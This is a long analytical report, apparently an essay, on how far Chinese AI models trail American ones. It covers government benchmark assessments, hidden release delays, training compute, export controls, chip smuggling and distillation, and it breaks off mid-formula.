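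ARC-AGI-2 alone shows a shorter lag than CAISI's whole suite. V4 Pro's 46% roughly matched or exceeded the official scores of Google and Anthropic models from November 2025, which puts it about five months behind. CAISI calculates scores differently from the test's owners, and its figures for American models are about six points lower than the official ones, so the real lag on this test may be slightly shorter. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, did worse, scoring below xAI's Grok 4 from the previous July.

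#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released the model on 16 June and said its programming ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and about 60% for the older Opus 4.6. With standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is too large to explain by chance. On three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6%, level with the best American models.

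Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months, compared with about eight for V4 Pro, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The May evaluation of V4 Pro gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning, which it tested with ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro did badly in that field, and the July evaluation of GLM-5.2 left it out. GLM-5.2 was no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. Its lag in cybersecurity alone was shorter, about four months, because it matched Claude Opus 4.6.

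Two weeks later, results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 differed even more from test to test. It had done well on Moonshot's own tests, and the German broadcaster DW reported that it rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking.

Its main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model can exploit each one. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole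 attack once in ten attempts, which only a handful of released models had done before.

K3 was much closer to the frontier on the tests Moonshot chose than in offensive hacking, a skill Moonshot may never have aimed for. The joint hacking result from UK AISI and CAISI does not show how far K3 lagged overall, and they did not estimate that.

### How far to trust the private results

CAISI's results are open to suspicion because the agency is under political pressure and might choose tests that favour American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate models from China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick greeted its first results with the words "American AI dominates".

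There are several reasons to doubt that the scores were seriously biased. CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing any results, and it reported V4 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used the mathematics prompt Z.ai recommends, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%. A British institute took part in the K3 study, and Chinese researchers were the ones who showed that Qwen2.5 had memorized MATH-500 problems. The political language came from the department's press release and was not part of the measurements.

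Fixing the set of tests in advance prevents CAISI from dropping those on which a Chinese model happens to do well, but CAISI could still choose fields where American companies are strong. V4 Pro's lag would shrink if mathematics and science had more weight.

Outsiders can't check PortBench, and CAISI had not yet released a full description of the test when it published the V4 Pro results. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping questions secret but publishing what a test measures, how it turns answers into scores and why anyone should believe it works, as is done for the SAT, the American college admission test. PortBench did not meet that standard in May. However, V4 Pro was almost equally far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which a separate foundation runs, and on the public CTF-Archive, so the evidence for a gap does not rest on PortBench alone.

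#### Faulty hosting and leaks

Private tests can also make Chinese models look worse than they are. Testers often run open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from the developer, and setup mistakes by those companies can lower a model's scores. METR and Epoch AI both use such servers, so these mistakes could account for part of the gap on private tests in the 17-test comparison.

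Faulty hosting can't explain the whole gap, because the gap remained when CAISI ran the open-weight models on servers it controls. With V4 Pro, the agency first confirmed that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, and it made the same kind of check for GLM-5.2 on two tests.

Private test questions are also more exposed to American developers than to Chinese ones. A tester can run an open-weight model without sharing the questions with anyone, but a closed model receives them through a service run by its developer or a cloud company, and either could keep a copy. Scale AI held back some GSM1k problems for this reason. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, which counts as private in the 17-test comparison. There is no evidence that American companies trained on any of these questions. If they did, the gap on private tests would look larger than it really is.

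#### A Chinese weakness or an open-weight one

Contamination affected Western models too. Phi, Mistral's smaller models and Codestral all did worse on new questions, and GPT-4 did worse on new programming contests than on old ones. In LiveCodeBench, the divide was between closed models and open-weight models with extra training, regardless of country.

The 2026 results can't separate the two explanations, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Developers of closed models have more paying customers, so they see a wider range of the work people want done. Smaller open-weight developers have stronger reasons to aim for the published tests, because that is how most people will hear of their models. If these differences are the main cause, American open-weight models should show the same weakness, and one result suggests that they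 may. In CAISI's December 2025 table, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss came within five points of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but trailed it by 20 or more points on SWE-bench Verified and both cybersecurity tests.

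## Models the laboratories had not released

Every lag given so far is measured from one release to another. But laboratories finish models before they release them, sometimes many months before, and this delay may differ between the two countries. The gap between finished models in 2024 would have been larger than the gap between releases if American laboratories waited longer than Chinese ones, and smaller if they waited less.

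### What a delay does to the lag

Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model at time *t*<sub>L</sub> and releases it *H*<sub>L</sub> months later. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good model at *t*<sub>F</sub> and releases it *H*<sub>F</sub> months later. The lag between the releases is

$$\text{release lag} = (t_F + H_F) - (t_L + H_L)$$

The true lag is the time between the two finishing dates:

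$$\text{true lag} = t_F - t_L = \text{release lag} + H_L - H_F$$

Suppose an American laboratory releases a model four months after finishing it, and a Chinese laboratory releases a comparable one six months later, one month after finishing it. The true lag is nine months. If both had waited four months, it would be six, the same as the gap between the releases. Evidence that OpenAI had a better unreleased model therefore doesn't show that the gap was larger than it looked, unless the American delay was also longer than the Chinese one.

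In a comparison of countries, *H*<sub>L</sub> ends when any American company releases a model that good, so one company withholding a model makes no difference if a rival has already released an equal one. Finishing dates are also imprecise, because laboratories keep training a model after the main run, and the released version may differ from the first.

### GPT-4's seven months

The best-documented long delay between training and release is GPT-4's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after training ended.

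OpenAI spent the time before GPT-4's release testing and changing the model. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, trained the model to refuse certain requests, and ran an internal attack test on the launch version four days before release. Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built an early version into its Bing chatbot in February.

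Qwen2-72B, the first Chinese model to equal GPT-4 on the ECI, came out 14.8 months after GPT-4. Adding the seven months that OpenAI held GPT-4 back gives a true lag of almost 22 months, minus however long Alibaba held Qwen2 back. The full seven months count because no other American company had released a model as good as GPT-4 in the meantime.

Seven months is a fair figure for test scores. OpenAI found that post-training hardly changed GPT-4's exam results, so the model probably had most of the ability that benchmarks measure by August 2022. The figure is too long for the finished product, because OpenAI describes an early version trained only to follow instructions and a launch version, released in March 2023, with further training to make it helpful and harmless.

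OpenAI took longer still to release the version of GPT-4 that reads images. Its *GPTV System Card* says that training also finished in 2022, but most users did not get access until September 2023.

### o3, announced and then changed

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a different model under the same name on 16 April 2025, almost four months later (OpenAI, 2025). The dates are therefore only a rough guide to how long OpenAI had a model before releasing it. Four months looks like a minimum, because OpenAI clearly had the announced model for some time before announcing it.

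The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-2. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of o3 solved 75.7% of 100 puzzles the foundation had kept from the public. The model made six attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated cost of $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

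The version of o3 released to customers in April did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it failed to answer most of the puzzles, so ARC Prize did not publish an official score.

OpenAI confirmed that the released model differed from the preview in several ways. It had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 practice puzzles, but did not train the released model on them directly. It had also adapted the released model for chat and enabled it to accept images. Customers could not get as much computing time per question as the preview had used.

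Part of the strength of OpenAI's unreleased December system therefore came from spending more money to run it, rather than from a better model, and part came from practice on one kind of puzzle. The system worked and could solve problems that no released model could, but at a price few people would pay. It was not the model OpenAI released in April, and it was not better at everything.

### How far behind DeepSeek-R1 looked

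DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3 but before OpenAI released it. The comparison between the two companies depends heavily on which OpenAI model is used.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, per cent | 79.8 | 79.2 | 96.7 (as announced) |
| ECI | 139.3 | 142.3 | 146.8 (as released) |

R1 was level with o1 in competition mathematics and 3.0 points behind it on the ECI, a gap equal to two and a half months of progress at the recent American pace of 14 points a year. It was 7.5 points behind o3, or more than six months. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* (2024) reports that o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, which means it missed one question. R1 missed about six in an average attempt.

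Nobody could have made this full comparison in January. The ECI score for o3 is for the April version, and OpenAI was the only source for the AIME score. A careful observer could have said that the best publicly available American model was about as good as R1 in mathematics, and that OpenAI had shown a considerably better model a month earlier.

By the hold-back formula, R1's true lag behind o1 in mathematics was about 4.3 months minus DeepSeek's delay, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI published o1's scores. The correction is larger for o3, because a lag counted from its release leaves out the nearly four months between its announcement and release. No American rival released a model that matched o3 during those months, at least on the ECI. Epoch AI gives Google's best model before o3's release, the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.0 points.

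OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January, soon after R1. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) had reported in December that OpenAI expected to release it in late January, though some people may have taken the release for a response to DeepSeek. o3-mini's ECI score of 141.0 was lower than o1's, so its release did not show what the full o3 could do.

### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model by using it. In late April 2024, a chatbot called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena with no named developer. It seemed at least as good as GPT-4. Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024) argued that the developer was probably one of the few well-known ones, because models that good were rare and expensive, and that several details pointed to OpenAI. Axios thought the chatbot was more likely to be an improved version of an existing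 model than a new one.

On 8 May, Willison (2024) noted in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that an error message from the chatbot had exposed details of OpenAI's own systems, which proved that OpenAI was the developer. By then the Arena had renamed the chatbot and was showing it only in blind votes. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May and acknowledged that it had been testing the model on the Arena. Outsiders had identified the developer and the model's rough level of ability two weeks before the release, but they could not tell from its text answers that it was a new model that also handled images and sound.

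The Arena routinely ran such tests. A developer could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, according to the rules LMSYS (2024) published. Once the rating had settled, LMSYS shared it privately with the developer, along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removed the model. The public leaderboard included only models that other people could use. The Arena's operators could therefore know that a hidden model was rated higher than everything on the public leaderboard, while the voters who had helped to rate it knew only that it had won. Arena still allowed anonymous tests in April 2026.

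Leaks usually give an earlier date than tests do, but they are harder to interpret. In November 2023, ten months before the release of o1-preview, press reports described an OpenAI project called Q* with promising results in mathematics. Later leaks identified it as the beginnings of o1. If the reports were right, OpenAI had only the idea and some early results in 2023, so counting those ten months as a delay in releasing a finished model would exaggerate OpenAI's lead.

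Competition results and public demonstrations are better evidence of ability because someone else sets the problems, as ARC Prize did when it tested o3. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical skill for some months. A result like this proves that the ability existed by a certain date, but not how long the laboratory had had it or what each answer cost.

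The paper *DeepSeek-R1* later revealed scores for four internal stages of the model. The experimental R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, while the final R1 scored 71.5%. On ArenaHard, the test built from Arena questions, R1-Zero scored 53.6% and the final model 92.3%. DeepSeek gave up some scientific accuracy to produce answers that people would want to read. Both DeepSeek and OpenAI therefore had internal versions that did better on particular tests than their eventual main products.

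### How long Chinese laboratories waited

No Chinese developer has published anything as clear as OpenAI's statement about August 2022, so the Chinese delay is the least certain number in the formula. DeepSeek has left more evidence of its delay than most of them.

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek opened its R1-Lite-Preview to anyone with a web browser and promised that downloadable models and access for programmers were "coming soon". R1 followed two months later. The preview was a different model, so the gap was not simply a delay in releasing R1. The preview had fewer parameters, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, while R1 was built on the much larger V3.

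There is better evidence that DeepSeek had an unreleased R1. DeepSeek wrote in its late-December technical report on V3 that it had used an internal R1 model to write some of V3's training examples, so some version of R1 existed at least 25 days before the release. That version may have been weaker than the final one, whose training used data prepared for V3. DeepSeek was also still testing R1 close to its release, because the results in the R1 paper include programming problems published as late as January 2025. All of this is consistent with a delay of one or two months, but not six.

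DeepSeek also tried out prototypes on the Arena in the months before R1 became famous. Anonymous testing was not only an American habit.

Chinese law added a possible delay that American companies did not face. Liza Lin of the Wall Street Journal reported that most generative AI models need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before public release. A company has to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether the model gives safe answers, and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

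This would lengthen *H*<sub>F</sub> and make Chinese models look later than they were. It is hard to say by how much, because a company can prepare the questions while still training the model, and one that has been through the process before is presumably faster. DeepSeek put a reasoning model online ten weeks after o1-preview despite the approval process.

### Were strong Chinese models kept secret?

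Some Chinese models of 2024 were missing from Western leaderboards because they had not been tested, rather than because they were secret. Baidu and ByteDance offered their best models as services in China but did not release the parameters. LMSYS accepted closed models but could not test every model. It described its choices as "rather ad-hoc", based on how much interest its community showed, so a service aimed at Chinese customers could easily be left out.

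These models were unfamiliar to Western observers, but people in China could use them. SuperCLUE was better placed to test Chinese services, and the best Chinese model was still about 8% behind o1-preview in its October 2024 results. If Baidu or ByteDance had been level with OpenAI, a tester in China should have noticed. Omitting these models could still affect individual rankings. By March 2026, ByteDance had the highest-rated Chinese model on the Arena.

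The stronger claim is that a Chinese laboratory had a model at or near the American frontier and kept it secret. Major announcements that gave outsiders little to examine made this easier to believe. In 2021, for example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented its very large Wu Dao 2.0, but outsiders found it hard to judge without a public model or a full account of its performance.

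A strong unreleased model should improve its developer's later releases. Suppose a Chinese company had a model as good as o1 at the end of 2024, with an ECI score of about 142. It would have been better than every Chinese model with an ECI score until DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025. The company would have had to withhold it for five months while a weaker model made DeepSeek famous worldwide. No Chinese model has held the overall ECI record since the data began in 2023. If a Chinese developer did secretly have the leading model, it never released that model or used it to build a successor that held the record.

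Chinese companies also had little motive to hide a lead, because a company that is behind gets attention, customers and recruits by showing that it has caught up. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model before it had a version ready for programmers, and 01.AI's founder emphasized that the company had passed a version of GPT-4o within months of that version's release. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had good reason to boast in 2024, but he talked instead about a gap in originality. Liang could not have known what every rival was doing, but his statement is hard to reconcile with a secret lead at DeepSeek.

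None of this rules out an unreleased model in a military or state laboratory, which would not need customers. Such a laboratory would still need a large share of China's limited supply of advanced chips, and no announcement, leak or competition result from 2024 suggests that any had a frontier language model.

As the leader, OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because no other company was about to release an equal model. A Chinese follower that waits that long risks releasing a model that another Chinese company has already beaten. This is a reason to expect *H*<sub>L</sub> to generally exceed *H*<sub>F</sub>, and the few available dates are consistent with it.

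| Model | Earliest firm evidence | General release | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training finished, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 |
| GPT-4o | on the Arena, late April 2024 | 13 May 2024 | at least 0.5 |
| o1 | scores published, 12 September 2024 | 5 December 2024 | at least 2.8 |
| o3 | announced, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | about 4, with changes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | internal version in use, by 26 December 2024 | 20 January 2025 | at least 0.8 |

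Most of these delays are minimums, and only one is Chinese, so comparing them gives a rough guess at best. In late 2024, American laboratories may have waited one to three months longer than Chinese ones to release their models. If so, the release lag of three or four months for ordinary chat models that autumn would correspond to a true lag of perhaps four to seven months.

### Hidden progress in 2026

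In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Access was restricted, but users knew what the model could do and Anthropic had published test results. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

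How much this concealed depends on the skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scored about as high on the ECI as scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. Paying customers could therefore use a model at the American frontier of general ability in April, and Anthropic's restriction added little or nothing to the gap between the countries. Released models were a poorer guide to American ability in hacking, which was the reason for the restriction.

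Delaying a model's public release can make the gap between publicly available models look shorter if no rival releases a comparable model in the meantime. In the same estimate, scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its restricted launch but only nine months after Fable 5 went on sale.

The record now rises faster, so a delay of the same length before release can hide a larger lead. When the record was rising by 6 ECI points a year, GPT-4's seven-month delay amounted to about 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, a laboratory could have as large an unseen lead as OpenAI had in early 2023 after waiting only three months.

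Results from internal models suggest that American laboratories have such leads. The mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof, found by an internal model, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Two days earlier, according to The Record, Anthropic had published four papers with new cryptography results, also from an internal model.

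Proofs are unusually good evidence about a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can confirm them without trusting the company or seeing the model. A proof shows that the laboratory's whole system reached a certain level, but not how much of that is due to a better model. Outsiders cannot tell from the proof how many failed attempts came before it, how much computing they took, or whether a model already on sale could have found it with the same effort.

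#### The Chinese turn to closed models

Chinese companies have become less willing to release their best models openly. 01.AI, Baidu and ByteDance already had closed models in 2024, but the change is clearest at Alibaba, which had built its reputation abroad on models that anyone could download. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max only as a service.

At first, Alibaba withheld little by keeping its Max models closed. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max 145.3 points, within a tenth of a point of an open-weight Qwen3 model from two months earlier. By May 2026, Alibaba's best model was Qwen3.7-Max, which was also the best Chinese model, open or closed, until Kimi K3 overtook it in July.

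A closed model still counts as released, because outsiders can test it through the developer's service and its score goes into the ECI like any other. But closing a model makes Chinese progress harder to check, because outsiders can no longer run it on their own machines, keep private test questions from the developer, or be sure that the model they tested last month is the one on offer today. It also gives a company more freedom to use a strong model internally, or sell it to a few customers, before offering it to everyone. If Chinese laboratories start doing that, *H*<sub>F</sub> will rise and their releases will make them look further behind than they are.

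So far there is more evidence of American laboratories delaying releases than of Chinese laboratories doing so. Unreleased models probably still make the true gap wider than the visible one, by about one to three months when no other American laboratory has released an equally capable model, and by close to nothing when one has.

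## Chips, training compute and learning from rivals' outputs

Outsiders can't test a laboratory's unreleased models, but they can estimate how much computing it used to train the models it released and how many chips it had for training more. These estimates can point to strength that test scores miss. If two models score the same but one took ten times as much computing to train, either the other model's developer was more efficient or the extra computing led to improvements that the tests didn't measure.

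### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For a language model it is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 counts operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

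DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

If every parameter had worked on every token, the total would have been 18 times as large.

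Dividing the compute estimate by the 2.664 million chip hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining gives about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is plausible, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

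Epoch AI publishes estimates for many models and labels each one by how much confidence it has in it.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | July 2024 | 38 | confident |
| Grok-2 | US | August 2024 | 30 | confident |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | June 2024 | 27 | speculative |
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | likely |
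| Mistral Large 2 | France | July 2024 | 21 | likely |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | September 2024 | 7.8 | confident |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.4 | confident |
| Qwen2-72B | China | June 2024 | 3.0 | confident |

The best Chinese models of 2024 took less compute to train than GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in 2022. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Llama's compute and parameter count imply about 15.6 trillion training tokens, nearly the same as V3, so almost all of the difference comes from Llama's larger number of active parameters, 405 billion. The estimate for GPT-4 is less certain because OpenAI published neither its parameter count nor its number of training tokens.

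### More efficient, or following a known path

These figures may mean that Chinese laboratories used compute more efficiently. V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a small fraction of the compute, and DeepSeek explained how it saved compute. Besides using a mixture of experts, it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

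The other reading is that repeating an achievement is always cheaper than making it first. Better methods and hardware steadily reduce the cost of reaching any given level. If the cost falls by a factor of *m* each year, a follower that arrives *t* years later needs only

$$\frac{C_{\text{follower}}}{C_{\text{leader}}} = \frac{1}{m^{t}}$$

Amodei guesses that *m* is about 4. Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4 on the ECI almost 15 months after GPT-4's release. For that delay, the formula gives a saving of about 5.5 times, and Alibaba used a seventh of GPT-4's compute. The comparison is rough because Amodei's factor measures cost, which cheaper hardware also lowers, but most of Alibaba's saving could have come simply from releasing its model later.

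DeepSeek was clearly more efficient than Meta. V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1, and typical efficiency gains over that time would cut training compute by less than a factor of two, not 11.

It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek was more efficient than American developers in general. Microsoft's small Phi-4, released two weeks before V3, took about a quarter of V3's compute, yet its ECI score was slightly above that of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier Phi models had lost several points on newly written arithmetic problems, so a high score for little compute can also come from training aimed at the kinds of questions used in tests.

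In *The State of Chinese AI* (November 2024), Gwern argued that if Chinese laboratories were mainly following Western ones, they should have fallen behind as training runs grew. In Gwern's view, one or two keen research groups could match a model trained on 128 chips, but each larger step would be harder to follow.

Training compute was diverging. Epoch AI compared the largest language models from China with those from the rest of the world, using data up to January 2025. Since late 2021, training compute had grown by 2.9 times a year in China and 4.8 times elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China would need about two years to reach the level already reached elsewhere, which implies a gap in compute of about eight times. A different fit to the Chinese trend gives growth of 3.5 times a year and a wait of a year and a half.

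American training runs then grew much larger, while most Chinese runs hardly grew. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 380 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and that Grok 4, released that July, took about 500 × 10<sup>24</sup>. It estimates 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Even Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used less compute than GPT-4, according to Epoch's speculative estimate of 15 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

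The Chinese models fell back much less than one would expect from those numbers. DeepSeek's updated V3 of March 2025 came within a point of GPT-4.5 on the ECI, with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Reasoning training had given laboratories another way to raise scores, and OpenAI itself turned away from ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about a sixth of its figure for GPT-4.5. Very large pretraining runs may also give models a breadth of knowledge that the ECI's tests hardly measure, in which case GPT-4.5 was further ahead than its score showed.

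### What $5.6 million paid for

Most public discussion of DeepSeek's efficiency concerned a single cost figure. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks it down as follows, assuming that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
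| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek pretrained V3 in under two months on 2,048 chips. The total cost is a notional rent, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. It also leaves out salaries and the earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, training methods and data. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an internal R1 model, and the 5,000 GPU hours of post-training presumably don't include the time spent training that model.

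These omissions are large for any developer. When the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai prepared to go public, they disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. Epoch AI compared those sums with the cost of their published models and found that final training runs made up a minority of the spending. It had found the same for OpenAI in 2024. In theory a follower needs fewer experiments, because others have already found out what works, but MiniMax and Z.ai still did most of this spending outside final runs.

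DeepSeek's own spending was probably far above $5.6 million too. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. The V3 run used about 4% as many chips.

Amodei also argued that V3's training cost fit the existing trend. If costs fall fourfold each year, a model trained a year after the leading American ones should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would be on trend. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3 was at most about eight times cheaper. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Sonnet's training compute is also eight times its figure for V3.

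The argument refutes the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. It is less convincing on the trend, because both factors are Amodei's own guesses. In 2020 he and his colleagues published an estimate of 1.68 times a year for progress in algorithms alone. V3 also scored higher on the ECI than the June 2024 version of Sonnet, by 6.5 points in Epoch AI's older data and by about three in the newer scores that separate V3's two versions. His adjustment for V3 being weaker may therefore not apply. Without it, the trend would predict only a fourfold saving, which DeepSeek would have beaten. Amodei partly answers this by saying that Sonnet remained much better at real programming work. He was also writing as the head of a competitor and in support of stricter limits on chip sales to China.

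### Export controls and scattered chips

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia could never legally sell its H100 there. It designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, and sold it until the 2023 rules banned its sale there. Nvidia's H20, which is less efficient for training but good at running finished models, remained legal to sell in China throughout 2024.

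DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of all three chips. Amodei thought that it had probably received its H800s before the ban and that any H100s must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. By Amodei's account, the controls had not yet put DeepSeek at much of a disadvantage, because its stock was within a factor of two or three of what the big American laboratories had.

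Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips better. The V3 report gives this some support. DeepSeek worked hard to hide the delays in exchanging data between chips, which Nvidia had made slower in the H800. But any developer would want the savings from 8-bit arithmetic and a mixture of experts, with or without controls.

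Gwern thought the controls worked in another way, by keeping China's chips scattered. He wrote that China might have hundreds of thousands of H100s, but in lots of a dozen here and a thousand there. During training, each chip works on a different part of the data or of the model, and the chips must combine their results at every step before continuing. Chips in different cities would spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. They can still run models for users or train small ones, but they can't easily train one very large model.

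Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus, one of the largest American sites, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) in September 2024, about 49 times as many as the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster. If Colossus had run for the same two months as DeepSeek's cluster and been used as efficiently, it could have carried out a training run of about 160 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

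V3 didn't need anything close to that, so the scattering of chips was a poor reason to doubt the Chinese models of 2024. It raised more doubt about whether Chinese laboratories could keep up if the next advance required a much larger training run.

### How many chips China had in 2024

Nobody outside China has a full count of the country's AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggled chips are the most uncertain part of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives two estimates of chips smuggled in 2024, its own and one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

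| Estimate | Smuggled chips, 2024 | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |

The ranges are wide because so little can be observed. One half of Epoch AI's method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of both ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips, before an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. The other half starts from known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of such cases.

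Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS, so the two estimates do not independently confirm each other. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports separate evidence from customs records, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2024 is more chips than Colossus, then the world's largest AI data centre, had that September. But the chips were sold in much smaller batches. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000, roughly the size of the cluster that trained V3.

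China also imported chips legally. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the American ban on it in April 2025, Chinese buyers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. According to Bernstein analysts cited by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia still had 66% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented.

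By the end of 2025, an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips had been smuggled into China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that this was about a third of all Chinese AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

### Learning from a rival's outputs

A laboratory with few chips can save computing by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training reduces the loss

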